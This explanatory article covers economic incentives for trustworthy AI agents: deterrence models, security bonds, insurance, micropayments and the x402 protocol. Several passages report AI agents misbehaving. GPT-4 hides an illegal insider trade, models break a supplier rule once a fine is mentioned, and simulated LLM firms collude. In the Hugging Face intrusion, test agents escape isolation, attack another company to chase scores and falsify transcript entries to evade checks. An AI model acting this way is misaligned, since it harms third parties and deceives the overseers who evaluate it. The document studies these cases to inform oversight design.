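# Economic incentives for trustworthy AI agents: micropayments, security bonds, reputation-based pricing and insurance

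## The problem of making misconduct unprofitable

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions without a person approving each one. The person or firm that runs an agent, called its operator, receives the agent's income, and a court or contract can make the operator pay for what the agent does. Agents now buy goods, hire other agents and handle money for people who cannot watch them, and the parties to these deals are often strangers. Economic incentives for trustworthy agents tie the operator's gains and losses to the agent's conduct, so that cheating leaves the operator poorer than honest work would.

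Proposals of this kind mostly draw on four instruments. A micropayment is a payment of cents or less that software makes for a single request, so a buyer who pays this way never has much money at risk at once. A security bond is money that the operator deposits in advance and forfeits for proven misconduct. Many sources call the bond a stake or collateral, and its forfeiture slashing. Reputation-based pricing lets an operator with a good record charge more, which gives the operator future income to lose. Insurance moves a possible loss to an insurer in return for a premium.

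### Why a stranger's agent is hard to trust

A shopkeeper who hires a local bookkeeper gets a good deal of protection without having to arrange it. The two have acquaintances in common, a court can locate the bookkeeper, and the shopkeeper can check the accounts. Little of this protection remains when the bookkeeper is an AI agent with an unknown operator in another country.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), which proposes an economy in which agents trade on their own account, points out that nobody can shame an agent into compliance or imprison it. A fine does not deter software that owns nothing. The buyer can sue the operator, but only if the buyer can find the operator and the sum justifies hiring a lawyer, which it rarely does in small trades. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the programme thesis of ARIA, a British public research funder, gives the example of two pence worth of traffic fumes,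 over which no one would draft a contract. Human supervision is also too expensive for such trades. Xu imagines agents that pay $0.001 for a single answer from a model and perform millions of such tasks a day, and a human check of any one of them would cost far more than the task.

An alternative to making misconduct unprofitable is to build agents that do not cheat, a problem ARIA deliberately sets aside. Its programme funds tools, mostly cryptography and secure hardware, that let agents make agreements with parties whose aims conflict with theirs, and its staff expect to make headway even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned". Economic incentives might also work with such agents. They require no insight into how an agent reasons, but they do require someone who minds losing money, who at present is the operator. Xu treats it as a defect that some human always holds the legal identity,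 the bank account or the cryptographic keys behind an agent, but this makes misconduct easier to deter, because that human is the one a penalty can hurt.

### The deterrence condition

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in a journal in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders on this view have ordinary motives and unusual costs and benefits. Let Y be the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment expressed in money. The offender ends up with Y − f if convicted and with Y otherwise, so the expected utility of the offence is

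p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U stands for the value the person puts on an amount of money. Someone who is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a gamble and its average result, values this at Y − pf. If honest work would have paid W, misconduct does not pay when

p × f > Y − W.

In words, the probability of a penalty times its size must exceed the gain over honest work.

Suppose that a buyer entrusts an agent with $1,000 to spend on supplies, and that the operator earns a $60 fee if the agent does the job honestly. The operator could instead divert $700 and forgo the fee, for a net gain of $640. If the buyer can prove the diversion 80% of the time, the penalty must exceed $640 / 0.8, or $800, to make cheating unprofitable. If the buyer can prove it only half the time, the penalty must exceed $1,280, which is more than the whole job is worth. Below a 64% rate of proof, no penalty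 limited to the $1,000 in the buyer's account is large enough.

The penalty here includes everything the operator hands over, including the stolen $700. An order to return the money would not deter cheating on its own. If cheating is proved 80% of the time, an operator who risks only repayment can expect to keep $140 from cheating, compared with $60 from working. The calculation also assumes that nobody penalises an honest operator by mistake and that the operator chooses deliberately. If an agent loses the money through a bug or because an outsider tricked it, the penalty can work only by making the operator more careful beforehand.

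For a risk-neutral offender, deterrence depends only on the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. Becker showed that people who like risk respond more to a change in the probability, while people who dislike risk respond more to a change in the penalty. Judges have long held that certain detection deters better than severe punishment, which in Becker's model implies that offenders, on balance, like risk. Estimates he cites for seven kinds of felony in the United States are consistent with this. There is little reason to apply that finding to a firm whose agents do thousands of small jobs. Such a firm earns close to the average return whatever its attitude to risk, so risk neutrality is a fair first assumption about it, though perhaps not about a lone operator with one agent.

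Detection costs money, while fines only transfer it. In Becker's model, the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is therefore to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. This is appealing for a job with a $60 fee, because a thorough audit of each job could cost as much as the fee. But a buyer who audited one job in a hundred, and whose audits always proved diversion when there was any, would need a penalty above $64,000, which an operator in this line of business may not be able to pay.

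### Operators who cannot pay

Lawyers call a person judgment-proof if they cannot pay what a court awards. Steven Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a party with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that brings a $100,000 liability exactly like one that brings a $30,000 liability, because it can lose only $30,000. In the deterrence condition, the penalty f therefore stops growing once it reaches the offender's assets, even if the court awards more.

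An operator who has $200 and can move the diverted $700 out of reach faces an expected penalty of $160 at an 80% rate of proof, so cheating beats the honest fee by $480. Much depends on whether the $700 can be recovered. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that when the gain from an activity is money that a court can seize, it adds to what the injurer has at stake. If the buyer could recover the $700 as well, the operator would be risking $900, which is enough to deter cheating at an 80% rate of proof but not at 50%.

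The same ceiling on what an operator can lose also weakens its incentive to take care. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 a job and lowers the chance of an accidental $1,000 loss by two percentage points. It saves the buyer $20 on average, so it is worth having. But an operator with only $200 to lose saves just $4 on average, so it leaves the safeguard out. In Shavell's 1986 model, parties whose assets are low enough take no care under strict liability, the rule that whoever causes a harm pays for it. They also enter risky lines of work that they would avoid if they had to bear the full expected loss. The negligence rule works somewhat better because a party who took proper care owes nothing, so taking care removes its liability entirely instead of slightly lowering the chance of it. But that rule requires someone to establish afterwards how careful the operator was, which is hard even when the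 worker is a person.

Wrongdoers can escape a penalty by being unable to pay it or by being impossible to find. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object that writers had used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" interchangeably. In the deterrence condition, limited assets cap the penalty, while disappearance lowers its probability. With agents the two will often occur together, since an operator who can vanish has little reason to leave money behind, so "judgment-proof" covers both here.

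A bond deals with this by collecting the penalty before the job begins. If the operator in the example has deposited slightly more than $800 with a third party, it no longer matters what else the operator owns or where the operator lives. The required rate of proof is still 80%. A bond also keeps out some honest people. An operator with $300 in the bank cannot post $800 to earn $60, however reliable the agent. The closest thing to a bond in Shavell's 2005 analysis is a rule that bars people from an activity unless they have a minimum level of assets. He found that the best minimum is below the full harm, because a higher one excludes too many people whose activity is worth more than its expected harm. A bond is stricter than this rule in one respect, because a third party holds the money, while the rule only requires people to have it. The right size for a bond and the cost of tying up the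 money depend on more than this one job.

With insurance, a solvent insurer covers the harm, and the operator pays for the risk in advance, in proportion to its likelihood. Shavell describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. Without insurance, the expected liability is only $1,000, because the person can lose at most $100,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, which gives the person a reason to consider whether the activity is worth it. In the running example, an insurer who put the chance of a $700 diversion at 2% would charge at least $14. At 10%, the premium would be $70, which is more than the fee, so the operator could not stay in business. This works only if the insurer can distinguish operators with a 2% risk from those with a 10% risk.

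Operators with few assets have little reason to buy such a policy voluntarily. Shavell observed that if a party with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards the $70,000 it would never have paid anyway. A buyer, a marketplace or a legislature must therefore require the insurance. A premium already paid does not change the temptation to misbehave during the job, and cover may make the operator less careful unless the insurer can observe its care and set the terms accordingly. In a 2005 paper, Shavell concluded that an asset requirement may be the better tool where insurers cannot observe care.

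### Money that programs hold

Someone has to hold the bond and decide when to pay it out. A bank or a lawyer can do this for large sums, but for small ones many proposals use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single computer can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules. In the simplest use, which Xu describes, one agent hires another for a computation and deposits the payment in a smart contract. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the program checks the proof and releases the payment. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party or a program holds a buyer's payment until the work is accepted.

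In Xu's account, the smart contract does the work of a court. That is plausible for a computation, where software can check a proof, but not for the buyer with $1,000 to spend on supplies. Software cannot check whether the boxes that arrived contain what the agent ordered. Someone outside the blockchain has to report that, so the rate of proof in the deterrence condition depends on that person's judgement and honesty.

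The deposits are usually in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, because a fall in a token's price can leave a bond too small to deter misconduct. If a token loses a third of its price over a weekend, an $800 bond is worth about $533, which is no longer enough when misconduct is proved 80% of the time.

Blockchains also make it easy to create new identities. Anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can open an account, and Xu sees an advantage in needing no approval, since agents have no passports. But one operator can run a hundred accounts that look independent, which computer scientists call Sybil identities. The operator can have them praise one another and drop any whose record goes bad. Xu suggests that agents without assets could pledge their reputation as collateral and have it damaged if they default. An operator who defaults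 then loses no more than the time and money it takes to start again under a new key, so the penalty is small unless a good record is slow or expensive to build.

### A proposal to use all four together

*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, August 2025) combines the four instruments in a single design. It describes a five-layer security architecture for agents based on "zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every request afresh, whoever sends it. The last layer consists of economic incentives. Agents earn small payments for useful services and good security practice, and those with higher trust scores can charge more. Some agents have to post bonds, which they lose if they behave maliciously and which help to compensate victims. Insurers cover losses from misbehaviour and adjust their premiums to the trust score.

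The trust score is a weighted average of four components:

T = αB + βR + γH + δC,

where B measures how closely the agent's recent actions match the expected ones, R is its reputation among other agents, H its past performance and C its compliance with rules. The weights add up to one, and whoever runs the system chooses them. The score also decays exponentially with time, so that an old record cannot shield an agent for ever.

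In a sum like this, a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, an agent that scores 1 on reputation, history and compliance but only 0.3 on recent behaviour still reaches 0.825. One of the paper's sample rules gives agents scoring above 0.8 access to documents, subject to some further checks. This agent would meet that threshold even though most of its recent behaviour looked wrong. Prices and insurance premiums both depend on the same score, so an error in it would distort both.

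Huang and colleagues write that the economic mechanisms are "designed to be self-sustaining" and will create positive feedback that improves security over time. A better score might bring an operator higher prices and cheaper insurance, and the operator might spend some of the extra money on security. But the feedback could just as easily hurt an operator who loses points after an honest error and then has less to spend on security.

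The paper does not test the claim. It gives no bond size, no rate at which cheating is proved and no estimate of what an operator gains by cheating, so readers cannot check whether the deterrence condition holds. One of its theorems states that trust scores settle at stable values, but the proof assumes that agents behave consistently, which excludes an operator who works honestly until a job is valuable enough to steal. The prototype manages identities, computes trust scores with Google's Gemini model and looks for suspicious chains of actions. It includes no payments, bonds or insurance, and the paper lists game-theoretic analysis and mechanism design among the subjects for future research.

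## Whether a penalty reaches the agent or only its operator

The deterrence condition assumes that whoever decides to cheat also loses the money. But an AI agent may take a harmful action that its operator never wanted, and the operator then pays despite gaining nothing. A penalty's effectiveness depends on whether the harm came from a dishonest operator, a hijacked agent, an honest mistake or an agent that broke a rule to finish its task.

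### Four sources of harm

The simplest case is a dishonest operator who sets up an agent to divert $700 of the buyer's money. The operator decides to steal, gains from the theft and pays the penalty if the buyer proves it, so a large enough penalty deters the operator. The agent's reasoning does not matter here because the agent is only a tool.

An outsider can also hijack an honest operator's agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads while it looks for supplies. If the agent then sends $700 to the outsider, the operator gains nothing and loses its fee. The outsider has posted no bond and signed no contract, so any penalty falls on the operator. That can still do some good if the operator could have prevented the hijack. Suppose a safeguard costs c per job and lowers the chance of a hijack by d. Leaving the lost fee aside, the operator saves money by adopting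 it when

d × q × f > c,

where q is the probability that the operator has to pay after a hijack and f is the amount. For a $10 safeguard that lowers the chance by two percentage points, q × f has to exceed $500. A duty to repay the $700 is enough if the buyer can enforce it 80% of the time, because the operator then expects to pay $560 per hijack. At 50% it expects to pay $350 and does better without the safeguard. Repayment alone does not deter a dishonest operator at an 80% rate of proof, but it works here because the operator never had the stolen money.

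The same calculation applies to unintended errors, such as an agent ordering 1,000 boxes of paper instead of 100. A penalty can reduce such errors only if the operator responds by testing the agent more or setting tighter limits, and some errors are not worth preventing. If the cheapest safeguard costs $30 a job and avoids $20 of expected harm, a penalty large enough to force its adoption wastes $10 a job.

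The hardest case is an agent that pursues its task by forbidden means. Suppose a buyer asks for cheap supplies and the agent gets them with a discount code that belongs to another company. The buyer saves money, and the operator may win customers because its agent finds low prices. Nobody told the agent to break the rule, but an operator who profits from the violation has a reason not to look closely. A penalty can give the operator a stronger reason to check. It can also change the agent's choice of method, but only if the agent treats the penalty as a cost.

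### What software has to lose

Xu notes that machines have no drive of their own to survive or prosper and take their goals from outside. An agent therefore avoids losing money only if its instructions or training make money relevant to its goals.

Proposals for agents that post their own bonds tend not to establish whether the penalty reaches the agent. *Governing the Agent-to-Agent Economy of Trust via Progressive Decentralization* (Chaffer, 2025) suggests giving each agent non-transferable tokens that record its conduct. A trading agent might pledge a token certifying that it obeys market rules in return for live stock-exchange data, and lose part of its stake if it manipulates prices. Chaffer expects such stakes to encourage ethical behaviour but does not test this. An agent that loses its token loses access to work, but the income from that work would have gone to its operator, so the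 penalty hurts the operator, like any other fine. Chaffer also proposes compulsory retraining after serious offences, which would change the agent whether or not it had taken the threat into account.

An operator who fears a fine can choose a more careful model, test it for longer or restrict what it may do. If the operator in the example requires approval for any payment that would take the agent's total spending above $100, a hijacker gets at most $100 instead of $700. None of this requires the agent to know that fines exist. Alternatively, the operator can tell or train the agent to count fines as costs and let it decide which actions are worth the risk. This is worth trying only if models respond sensibly to penalties.

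### Experiments with fines

In an early experiment from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a trading agent and varied its risk of being caught. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) recount in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade under pressure from management and then hid its reasons from its manager. Strong prohibitions in its instructions made such deception rarer but did not end it.

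Okamoto and colleagues studied fines more directly. They gave twelve language models the job of a company's purchasing assistant, told them to keep costs down and asked them to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation required an environmental certificate for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. Any fine would also have fallen on the company, so it gave the assistant a reason to comply only because of the instruction to keep costs down.

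The smallest fine was $2,400, and the instructions called an audit "unlikely". A company that cares only about money would ignore this fine, since it would only cancel the saving even if an audit were certain. The middle fine was $4,800, with an audit "possible", which makes compliance worthwhile if the chance of paying the fine exceeds 50%. The largest was $7,200, with an audit "likely", which makes compliance worthwhile if that chance exceeds a third.

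When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. Adding the small fine lowered compliance in seven models and left the other five at 100%. Among the seven, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, its Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 48%, and the rest fell by 4 to 21 percentage points.

A profit-maximiser would have broken the rule in both conditions, because compliance was the less profitable choice in each. Most of the models obeyed the command when it mentioned no fine, but some of these began to weigh costs when it did. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in which fining parents for collecting their children late made lateness more common, because parents treated the fine as a fee. The experiment does not establish that the fine itself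 caused the change in the models, because the sentence that introduced it also told them that an audit was unlikely. Models that were not told of a fine may also have assumed that the penalty was worse than $2,400.

Large fines did not make the models weigh costs consistently either. In another version, the instructions said that the rule was not mandatory, but that breaking it carried the $7,200 fine and an audit was likely. Four models always complied, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 18% of the time and GLM 4.7 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 27%. Based on expected cost alone, both should have chosen the certified supplier. They may have taken the permission to use any supplier literally.

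These results give an operator some reason to prohibit violations outright without telling the agent about the fine. The operator can also check the agent's written reasoning before each purchase. The model mentioned the rule in its reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so such a check could have flagged most of them. A penalty on the operator might give it a reason to run these checks, even where describing a penalty to the model would have made matters worse.

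*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that paid fines, whereas the purchasing assistants only read about them. The agents ran two firms in a simulated Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Both firms sold the same two products, and each could earn more by concentrating on one and leaving the other to its rival, which amounts to dividing the market. The agents were language models told to maximise long-run profit, and they had no way to talk to each other. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, and ran 90 simulations under each of three sets of rules.

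The first set placed no restraint on the firms, and the second instructed them not to collude. The third added an automated monitor that looked for suspicious patterns in output and market shares. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profits, with a minimum of $200. Persistent offenders could be suspended. Even if a 35% fine were certain, it would make colluding less profitable than competing only if competing earned more than 65% of the collusive profit, which is one reason for fines to rise.

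The average collusion score was 3.1 without restraints, 3.0 with the prohibition and 1.8 with the monitor and fines, on a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). Severe collusion occurred in 50%, 44% and 6% of simulations, respectively. The prohibition seems to have backfired with pairs of GPT-5 Mini, whose average rose from 2.9 to 3.6. The fines lowered the average in all six pairings.

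This is the best evidence so far that penalties can change what agents do, but it does not isolate the effect of the fines. Firms under the monitor also received a notice each round stating their status and advising them to spread production across both products, and no comparison group got the notices without the fines. The monitor also relied partly on the same measures of concentration and specialisation as the researchers' collusion scale, so an agent that learned to pass the monitor's checks would score well on that scale even if it found another way to keep prices high. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves account for some of that drop.

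The monitor issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 simulations involved at least one sanction. If the threat of sanctions had fully deterred the agents, the monitor would have issued hardly any, unless it often accused innocent firms. The agents probably changed course partly because they had already been fined. Learning from fines may be acceptable in a market with many small rounds, but it offers little protection against a single theft of $700. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training future agents on profit after penalties, which might teach them what penalties cost before they start work.

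Results from simpler games are less encouraging. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four agents decided over ten rounds how much to pay into a common fund. People usually contribute more in such games once they can punish each other, but the agents did not, at any model size tested. But some agents punished the most generous contributor, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents would respond to well-targeted penalties. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) covers older models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. Behaviour often reversed when the language changed from English to Vietnamese. In one Vietnamese version with small payoffs, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have misread the units and maximised its penalties. Newer models may not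 make that mistake, but an operator who relies on stated fines should test those fines in every language the agent will use.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research access to about 1,300 transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a large case of agents pursuing a task by forbidden means.

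Each agent's task in the test was to break into a target program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents' apparent motive was the score. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in how the automatic scoring worked and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Some had more than one motive, and 21 wanted to help other agents. None of the listed motives involved money. An AI model sorted the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely, but the transcripts they quote are consistent with its results. If the agents had been warned that Hugging Face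 might sue, the threatened loss would have been OpenAI's, and they had no evident instruction to avoid that.

A penalty in points did affect the agents. Under the instructions, any method other than the specified one would fail. One agent considered tampering with the scoring but decided against it because it estimated the risk of ruining its own task at more than 10% and the possible benefit at less than 5%. This reasoning follows the deterrence condition, with points in place of money.

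Many other agents responded to the threat of disqualification by hiding what they had done. They soon worked out how to produce the right answer illegitimately, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. They therefore put a great deal of effort into making the record look legitimate, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified entries. In terms of the deterrence condition, they were trying to lower the probability of a penalty. OpenAI had not set up the check they feared, and the agents had inferred the threat from a published paper about the test.

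The threat also stopped deterring agents that thought they had already failed. Other agents urged them to run experiments that could wreck their own tasks, arguing that they had no score left to lose. One agreed, reasoning that its utility was "maybe already near zero". These agents were much like a judgment-proof operator, because a penalty that takes everything for the first offence cannot deter a second one. Some agents also risked their own tasks purely to help others, and a penalty on an individual score has little effect on an agent that will give up its score for the group.

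Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. In one of the exceptions, an agent asked the others about emailing the owner of a private dataset for access. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system. The first agent dropped the idea, although no score or payment depended on the answer.

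Financial penalties could have influenced OpenAI, which unlike many operators is easy to find and able to pay. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once on shared infrastructure, some for days. In early July it paused some evaluations after learning that agents had been able to gain administrator access to part of that infrastructure. It replaced the affected system and approved a restart on 7 July, four days before the main attack. OpenAI could have waited longer before restarting, paid for better separation between agents, or removed the impossible tasks it could identify.

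Liability for the damage would have made each of these precautions more attractive, by the same calculation as for the $10 safeguard. But that calculation depends on the operator's own estimate of how much a precaution lowers the risk. If OpenAI's managers thought an attack on another company was almost impossible, even the threat of a very large fine would have had little effect on the restart. The threat might have had more effect earlier, by giving the company a reason to find out what its agents could do.

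### Agents that calculate well

The models in these experiments respond to penalties unevenly, though later models may do better. An agent that reliably maximised profit could be easier to deter than a person, because people misjudge risks, act in anger and sometimes break rules they would gain by keeping. The agent would stop breaking a rule as soon as the expected penalty exceeded the gain, so whoever set the penalty could calculate how large it had to be. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues similarly defend their approach on the grounds that it requires agents only to respond to profits and penalties, not to accept any norm.

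*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) offers some support for this view. In its simulated marketplace, a seller loses reputation if complaints exceed an allowance for the false ones that honest sellers receive. The researchers told a seller run by a language model to lie only as much as the allowance would hide, but it lied far more and its reputation collapsed. It also did more harm to consumers than a seller that calculated perfectly (0.24 to 0.35 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.023). But the harm from the perfect calculator rose to 0.125 when false complaints were four times as common, because the larger allowance needed to protect honest sellers also hides more lies.

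The same skill would help an agent find profitable violations. Nobody told the firms in the Cournot market to collude, yet half of the unrestrained simulations ended in severe collusion. One agent's discovery can also spread quickly to others. At Hugging Face, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. If an operator runs thousands of copies of one agent, a loophole found by one copy could be in use on every job within a day.

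If the buyer in the running example can prove diversion less than 64% of the time, a penalty capped at $1,000 is too small to deter it. An agent that only maximises profit would take the $700 on every such job. Five of the twelve models in the purchasing experiment obeyed a rule they had been commanded to follow even when breaking it was clearly profitable, but telling an agent to think only of profit may remove that restraint. Where misconduct is hard to prove, it seems safer to give the agent a flat prohibition and penalise the operator.

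## Charging for each request

Unlike fines and forfeited bonds, a charge for each request does not depend on someone proving that an agent misbehaved, because everyone pays it, honest or not. The probability of paying in the deterrence condition is therefore 100%, but the charge has to be small enough for honest users to bear.

### What a cent can do

Micropayments can reward good service. Suppose an agent buying office supplies pays another agent one cent for each price quote. If the quotes are wrong, the buyer has lost a few cents and can go elsewhere, while an agent that gives reliable quotes keeps earning.

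A buyer can sometimes split a larger job in the same way. Instead of handing over $1,000 at once, the buyer could release it in 100 instalments of $10, pay $0.60 of the fee after each, and stop as soon as money went missing. An operator who stole the first instalment would gain $10 but lose the whole $60 fee. Stealing the last instalment would still be profitable, since only $0.60 of the fee would remain, but the buyer would lose $10 instead of $700. This works only if the buyer notices a theft before releasing the next instalment, and it doesn't help if the agent needs $700 at once for a printer.

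A charge can also make abuse expensive in bulk. If a website charges one cent a request, an ordinary user who makes a hundred requests pays $1, and someone who makes a million abusive ones pays $10,000. Let v be what the abuser gains from an average request and c the charge. The abuse is profitable only if

v > c.

Even a one-cent charge per message can stop spam, because each message brings in very little. If one message in a million leads to a sale, that sale has to bring in more than $10,000 to cover the charges. But the operator who diverts $700 may need only one request to do it. Deterring that theft would take a charge of more than $640, over ten times the fee for honest work.

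Even against spam, the charge works only if the abuser loses money by paying it. Abusers lose nothing if they pay from a stranger's account or into one of their own.

### Postage for email

Dwork and Naor (1993), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, described a scheme they had first proposed in 1992, in which a sender's computer must solve a moderately hard puzzle before it can access a mailbox or other shared resource. One such puzzle is to find a square root modulo a prime number, which takes a computer much longer than checking the answer by squaring it. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but a bulk mailer would run out of processing time.

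The puzzles were meant to avoid charging real money. At one cent an email, the world's senders would have paid $91 billion a year, according to *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004). But Laurie and Clayton concluded that puzzles would fail too. They calculated how hard a puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be if spammers solved it on computers they had broken into. The two answers were similar, and they compared them with data from a large internet provider. A later paper, *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work*, restates their objection that any puzzle hard enough to stop spammers from profiting would also harm legitimate senders, especially those with slow devices.

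The same objection applies to charges in money. A single price cannot separate abusers from honest users if the abusers gain more from a request than many honest users do. An attacker who hijacks other people's agents could also make those people pay the charges.

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed a refundable charge they called an attention bond. A stranger who sends a message deposits a small sum, and the recipient can return it, or keep it if the message was unwelcome. If the deposit is one cent, and recipients keep it for 5% of an ordinary user's messages and 95% of a spammer's, a hundred ordinary messages cost five cents, instead of $1 without refunds, while a million spam messages still cost $9,500. Recipients could therefore set the deposit well above a cent without driving honest senders away. But somebody again has to judge each message, and here the judge is the recipient, who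 gains by keeping the money.

### How an x402 payment works

The engineers who wrote the rules of the web expected small payments to become routine. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, in 1997 they set aside a status code, 402 "Payment Required", for websites that charge for a page. Hardly anyone used it, and websites turned to advertising instead. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) points out that card payments often carry a fixed fee of about $0.30, which would take nearly all of a $0.31 payment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the low use more to the effort of deciding whether each page is worth a few cents.

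Software can make thousands of such decisions without tiring of them, and some blockchains now move money for a fraction of a cent. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already lets their owners charge AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol, or shared set of rules for software, that puts the old reply code to use. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, give the example of an agent that buys weather data for one cent:

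1. The agent asks a server for the data, as a browser asks for a web page.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and states the price, the currency, the account to pay and a deadline.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount with its cryptographic key and repeats the request with the authorisation attached. The authorisation contains a single-use number, so that nobody can collect the payment twice.
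4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a go-between that checks the signature and whether the account holds enough money.
5. The facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network's fee. The money moves to the seller, nearly always in the dollar stablecoin USDC.
6. The server delivers the data.

The exchange takes a few seconds, and the agent needs no account with the seller.

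Hodge (2026) explains in *Who's Actually Paying?* that the best-known alternatives to x402 deal with other parts of a purchase. Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorised what the agent buys. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from merchants while talking to an AI assistant. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, is closer to x402 because it handles payments between machines. It launched in March 2026 and, by Visa's count, settled about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks.

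### When payment and delivery come apart

A facilitator can check a signature in milliseconds, but a blockchain takes longer to record a payment and longer still to make it irreversible. Some servers therefore deliver after the check but before the payment settles. If the payment then fails, the seller goes unpaid and cannot take back an answer that the agent has already read. Sometimes the payment goes through but the server refuses to deliver, leaving the buyer to dispute a one-cent charge. Visa notes that the industry has no established way to reverse a payment that went wrong, particularly when agents pay other agents in a chain.

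Some designs deliberately delay payment until well after delivery. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a marketing agency's agent made nine payments for research and images. The sellers checked a signed voucher before delivering, and Mastercard said sellers could redeem such vouchers later in batches. Batching avoids settling each payment separately, but a seller who delivers against an unredeemed voucher is extending credit unless someone has set the money aside.

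Two security analyses from May 2026 examined whether x402 reliably links payment to delivery. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the protocol, four official software kits and a live deployment against five requirements. Two of these are that each authorisation should pay for only one delivery and that sellers should start costly work only once a payment is confirmed or locked. The paper reports four classes of flaw. None of the four kits reliably tied a payment to the item it was meant for, and in the worst tests the seller delivered everything and collected nothing.

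Li and colleagues ran more than 25,000 payment requests through test systems and examined three software kits and four public services on a test network. Some of their attacks obtained service without payment, and others caused the buyer to be charged without receiving service. In one trial, a server provided its service 248 times for a single payment. Both teams reported their findings to the companies concerned.

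A seller may not care about losing one cent, but these flaws also make the charge a weaker deterrent. If an abuser gets 248 answers for one cent, each answer costs about 0.004 cents, and much more abuse becomes profitable. Sellers can prevent most of this by recording used payments, tying each payment to one item and waiting for settlement. In simulations by Li and colleagues, waiting for more blockchain confirmations made reversed payments too rare to detect but increased the delay from 1.6 seconds to about 25.

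Careful engineering does not solve one further problem that Ling, Chen and colleagues identified. Some AI services set their price by the visible answer, although the model also does hidden reasoning that the seller has to pay for. Let the cost of producing the same visible answer range from C_min to C_max, and let P be its price. A user whose request needs the least reasoning pays P / C_min times its cost, while an abuser who provokes the most reasoning receives C_max / P times what they paid for. Multiplying the two gives

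(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min,

whatever the price. If the cost ranges from one cent to nine, the best compromise is a price of three cents, which overcharges one user threefold and undercharges the other threefold. This happens without any bad intent as well. In collections of real prompts, 15–25% inflated the hidden reasoning more than fivefold. A seller can escape the dilemma only by charging for something other than the visible answer or by limiting the hidden work.

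Payments also reward good service only if agents choose good sellers. Li and colleagues added an invented seller, with a carefully worded description, to each of 12 categories in a catalogue of services. Three language models picked the invented seller in about 70% of their decisions. The protocol pays whichever seller the agent picks and doesn't check the quality of the answer. Holding the money in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work would help, but evaluating a one-cent answer will usually cost more than a cent.

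### How much of the traffic is genuine

By May 2026, x402 had carried about 130 million transactions, according to a public dashboard cited by Ling, Chen and colleagues. Many people read such totals as counts of purchases by AI agents. For instance, wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* attributes, in its headline, all 138 million payments on Base to AI agents. Base is the blockchain that carries more than half of x402's traffic. The documentation for Dune's *Agentic payments*, a widely used data set, classifies such payments as business-to-business commerce and marks that label as high-confidence.

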